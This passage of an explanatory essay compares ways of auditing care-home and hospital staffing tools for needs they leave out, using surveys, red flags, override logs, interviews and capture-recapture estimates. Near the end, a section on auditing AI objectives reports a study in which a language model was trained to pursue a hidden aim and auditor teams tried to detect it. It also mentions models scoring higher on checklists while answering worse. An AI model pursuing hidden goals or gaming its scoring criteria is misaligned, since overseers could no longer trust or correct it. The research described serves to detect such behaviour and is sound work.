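Nurses seem to report much more missed care when they are prompted with a list. The nurses in charge of the 81 English wards reported necessary care left undone on only 5% of shifts, whereas at least 75% of nurses in the surveys that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed reported omitting some care. The comparison isn't exact, because some surveys covered longer periods, and the nurses in charge answered for a whole ward and counted only care missed because of too few staff. But the English survey from the section on missed care also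 asked about a single shift, and most of its nurses had missed some care. An auditor who relies on a yes-or-no question could conclude that very little care is being missed.

Prompts also have the opposite weakness, because nurses may not mention anything the list leaves out. A blank line at the end, and a few minutes to fill it in, would help.

England also has a faster warning system, known as red flags. It followed the public inquiry into failings at Mid Staffordshire hospital, which blamed low staffing in part for what Griffiths and colleagues quote as "conditions of appalling care" and called for national guidance. In 2014, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, listed events that should prompt the nurse in charge to consider calling for more staff:

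- a patient doesn't get planned medication
- pain relief is more than 30 minutes late
- staff don't check or record vital signs as planned
- staff delay or miss regular checks on patients' basic needs
- a shift is short of registered nurse time by more than eight hours or 25%, whichever comes first
- a ward has fewer than two registered nurses

If a shift has a stated requirement of 24 hours of registered nurse time, the 25% limit applies, so a shortfall of more than six hours is a red flag. But if a tool calculated that requirement and left out four hours of necessary work, the ward could be ten hours short before anyone raised the flag. People can notice late pain relief without the tool's figure, so the omission wouldn't hide it.

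None of the six red flag events concerns a patient's fear or need for company. Hospitals may add their own red flags, and NICE wants them to tell patients and families how to report them, so a ward could count an hour that a frightened patient spends alone, but only if somebody thought of it first. A month with few reports could also mean that staff were too busy to file them, so the wards with the worst shortages may look better than they are.

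### Overrides and refused requests

Managers who ask for more staff than the tool recommends are often describing something the tool got wrong. A company could log each request with the tool's figure, the number of staff the manager wanted, the reason in the manager's own words, and the decision. If managers in ten buildings mention slow lifts, the cause is probably a general omission in the tool rather than something unusual about each building.

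The log must include refusals, because an analyst who read only the granted requests would learn mainly about needs that managers could document. Suppose a chain receives 200 requests in a year and grants 80. Those 80 will tend to involve needs like the small lifts that won Brookdale's Chicago building an exception. Requests on behalf of lonely or frightened residents are more likely to be among the 120 refused, because managers find those needs hard to put into numbers.

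Some requests for extra staff time are never logged. If exceeding the tool's figure can cost managers their bonus, as former Brookdale employees described, they may stop asking. A fall in requests after such a rule would then be better evidence of the rule's effect than of the tool's accuracy. An auditor could privately ask managers what they would have requested, or compare regions with different penalties. The auditor could also record when staff use extra time without permission, for example by staying late to sit with someone.

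Managers can also exaggerate their requests. One who expects to get half of what she asks for may ask for twice as much, and one who dislikes the tool may object to everything. This matters less for finding omissions than for setting a budget, because the auditor is interested in the reasons and can check the hours afterwards. There is little published evidence on how well such audits work in care homes. In their review of staffing tools, Griffiths and colleagues urge researchers to study how hospitals use the tools they have instead of developing more, and override logs would be a cheap place to start.

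### Talking to residents and families

Asking residents open questions can reveal needs that no nurse or manager has noticed. An interviewer who asks "What do you miss?" can learn that the woman longs to go outdoors, even if it appears on no form. The structured interview with 24 topics from the first section is better for comparing homes, but it reveals only needs that fit one of those topics.

The chance of finding a rare need depends on how many people the interviewer meets. Suppose three of a home's 60 residents have the same unlisted need. An interviewer who picks ten residents at random has a 43% chance of meeting at least one of them. With 20 interviews the chance is 71%, and with 30 it is 88%. If each of the three has only a 50% chance of mentioning the need, ten interviews will uncover it 23% of the time. Finding no unlisted needs in ten interviews is therefore weak evidence that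 a home has none.

Choosing residents at random matters as much as how many are interviewed. If staff suggest whom to interview, they will tend to choose people who talk easily. For residents with severe dementia, an auditor may need to observe them for an afternoon or interview a relative who knows them well. Relatives also miss things, since a daughter who visits every Sunday doesn't see how her mother spends the days without her.

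Some residents also fear that a complaint will make staff treat them worse, and others have stopped expecting anything. An interviewer from outside the home may hear more, especially on a second visit. Oregon's trained volunteer ombudsmen have legal authority to enter a facility and approach residents freely. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the volunteers try to settle problems informally and at the lowest suitable level of management. This probably helps the resident sooner, but if nobody collects what the volunteers hear, an omission shared by forty homes can look like unrelated individual complaints.

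### Outcomes that the tool doesn't use

An auditor can also look for places where the tool reports adequate staffing but people still do badly. A comparison of this kind produced the American evidence that one hospital tool undercounted the work of admitting and discharging patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health score in a similar way.

This method can detect a need that nobody has named if neglecting it affects something on record. But the effect may be too small to notice in one home. Suppose that neglecting an unlisted need raises the share of residents who break a bone in a year from 5% to 7%. In a home with 60 residents, that is three people one year and perhaps four the next, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,200 residents, or roughly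 37 such homes, in each group. A regulator or a large chain could collect that much data, but the manager of one home couldn't.

The choice of outcome also limits what the audit can find. To learn whether residents are lonely, the auditor would have to measure loneliness directly, and somebody would first have to suspect that it mattered.

A bad outcome also has many possible causes. Homes where residents do unexpectedly badly may have sicker residents, poor managers or an outbreak of flu. An auditor can use the comparison to choose which homes to visit, and may learn the cause from interviews there.

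### Estimating what is still unseen

After several of these audits, a home may have a long list of unmet needs but not know how complete it is. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose a nurse and a social worker visit the woman's facility separately, and each writes down unmet needs that the staffing tool has no line for. The nurse lists 20 and the social worker 15, with 10 on both lists, so they have found 25 different needs between them. The nurse found 10 of the social worker's 15, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the needs there are, her 20 must be two thirds of 30:

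N = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

About five needs are therefore still unlisted, though this estimate is rough because it is based on small counts. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% range for the total is about 23 to 36. The reviewers have already found 25, so between zero and about 11 could remain.

The calculation assumes that the patient's needs stay the same between the visits and that the reviewers can tell when two entries describe the same need. "Lonely" and "wants visitors" might be one need or two. It also assumes that the reviewers work independently. If the social worker read the nurse's notes first, the overlap might rise from 10 to 14. The estimate would then be 21.4 needs, and the list of 21 found would look almost complete. If the two reviewers deliberately looked for different things and shared only five needs, the estimate would rise to 60.

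The most troublesome assumption is that all needs are about equally easy to find. Suppose there are ten more needs that neither reviewer would ever notice, perhaps because residents are too embarrassed to mention them. The true total is then 40, but neither list changes, so the estimate is still 30. Capture-recapture estimates only how many more needs this kind of reviewer would find with further effort.

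Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain in a program or design. Several inspectors read it separately, and the estimate comes from the overlap between their lists of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A care home would do well to send four or five reviewers with different backgrounds and treat the estimate as a minimum.

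### Auditing the objectives of AI systems

Researchers who train language models against checklists have started to look for missing criteria in similar ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers with and without the checklist, and the verdict reversed. Like asking a nurse whether a shift had enough staff, this comparison shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead used a second list, written by doctors and kept out of training. That list could reveal only omissions the doctors had thought of.

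*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) describes a method that lets the audit change the objective. During training, the method compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. Another language model describes what separates the better answers from the worse, and these descriptions become new criteria on the checklist. Models trained this way did up to 8% better on several tests than models trained on a fixed checklist. However, the method depends on differences between the answers. If neither model considers whether the person asking is frightened, comparing their answers won't suggest a criterion for it. Similarly, comparing two homes where nobody sits with residents won't reveal a need for company.

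In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested auditors by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. The teams were looking for an aim that somebody had added, which is easier to recognise than a missing consideration, but the same design would also work for testing whether auditors can find omissions.

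A regulator could test audits by deleting a line from a staffing tool and seeing which audits detect the omission. Oregon did something like this by accident when the 2021 trial version of its tool had no line for bathing, and the facilities noticed. Any useful audit would catch a missing line for bathing, but that gap is so easy to spot that an audit that catches it may still miss the omission of company. The regulator should also delete a less conspicuous line, such as emotional checks.

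### Who can act on a finding

An audit helps residents only if the result reaches somebody who can change the objective or the roster. A nurse in charge who sees a red flag can ask for another nurse that afternoon, but she can't revise the tool. If Oregon's inspectors find that a facility is failing its residents, the state can require higher staffing there, but adding an element to the list that every facility uses requires a new rule. Under the 2024 law, the department must assess how such a change would affect facilities, residents and staff before finalising it. Operators had asked for this reasonable protection after a year of shifting requirements, but it also means a missing element takes longer to add.

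Informal settlements can keep a finding from becoming known outside the facility where it was made. Oregon's inspectorate often used emails and letters of agreement instead of formal licence conditions, and Alvarez & Marsal warned that this made problems harder to track across the system. A facility that agrees by email to start an afternoon visiting hour may solve the problem for its own residents, but the people who maintain the tool will not hear about it.

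The health score is a better example because the manufacturer repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on its own data and tried a new target. England's hospital tool also gained separate levels for patients who need a nurse with them at all times. In both cases, the people who controlled the measure received evidence they could use.

A regulator could make this more likely by requiring whoever maintains the tool to respond to every omission an audit reports. Within, say, three months, they would have to add a line for the need, reserve time for it, or explain in writing why it should not count. Even a refusal would be an improvement, because residents and families could dispute the reason.

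The table compares the audits by what they can detect. "Known to staff" and "known only to residents" both refer to needs missing from the tool's list.

| Audit | Wrong or outdated figure for a listed need | Omitted need known to staff | Omitted need known only to residents or families | Need that nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of assessments and rosters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payroll checks | Only false staff hours | No, unless they cover uncounted workers | No | No |
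| Inspectors' interviews and observation | Yes | Yes, if they ask beyond the list | Sometimes, depending on whom they meet | Rarely |
| Nurses' judgement of each shift | Yes, but can't tell it from an omission | Yes, if nurses give reasons | Rarely | Can signal a gap without naming it |
| Missed-care surveys | Sometimes | Yes, if the survey lists it | Only in patient versions | No |
| Red flags | Sometimes | Only if it is a listed event | Only if it is a listed event | No |
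| Overrides and refused requests | Yes | Yes, unless managers fear asking | Only if somebody tells the manager | Rarely |
| Open-ended interviews | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, with enough interviews | Sometimes, as a resident describes it |
| Outcomes outside the tool | Sometimes | If neglect affects a recorded outcome | If neglect affects a recorded outcome | Can signal a gap without naming it |
| Capture-recapture | No | Estimates how many remain | Estimates how many remain, if reviewers talk to residents | No, if no reviewer could notice it |
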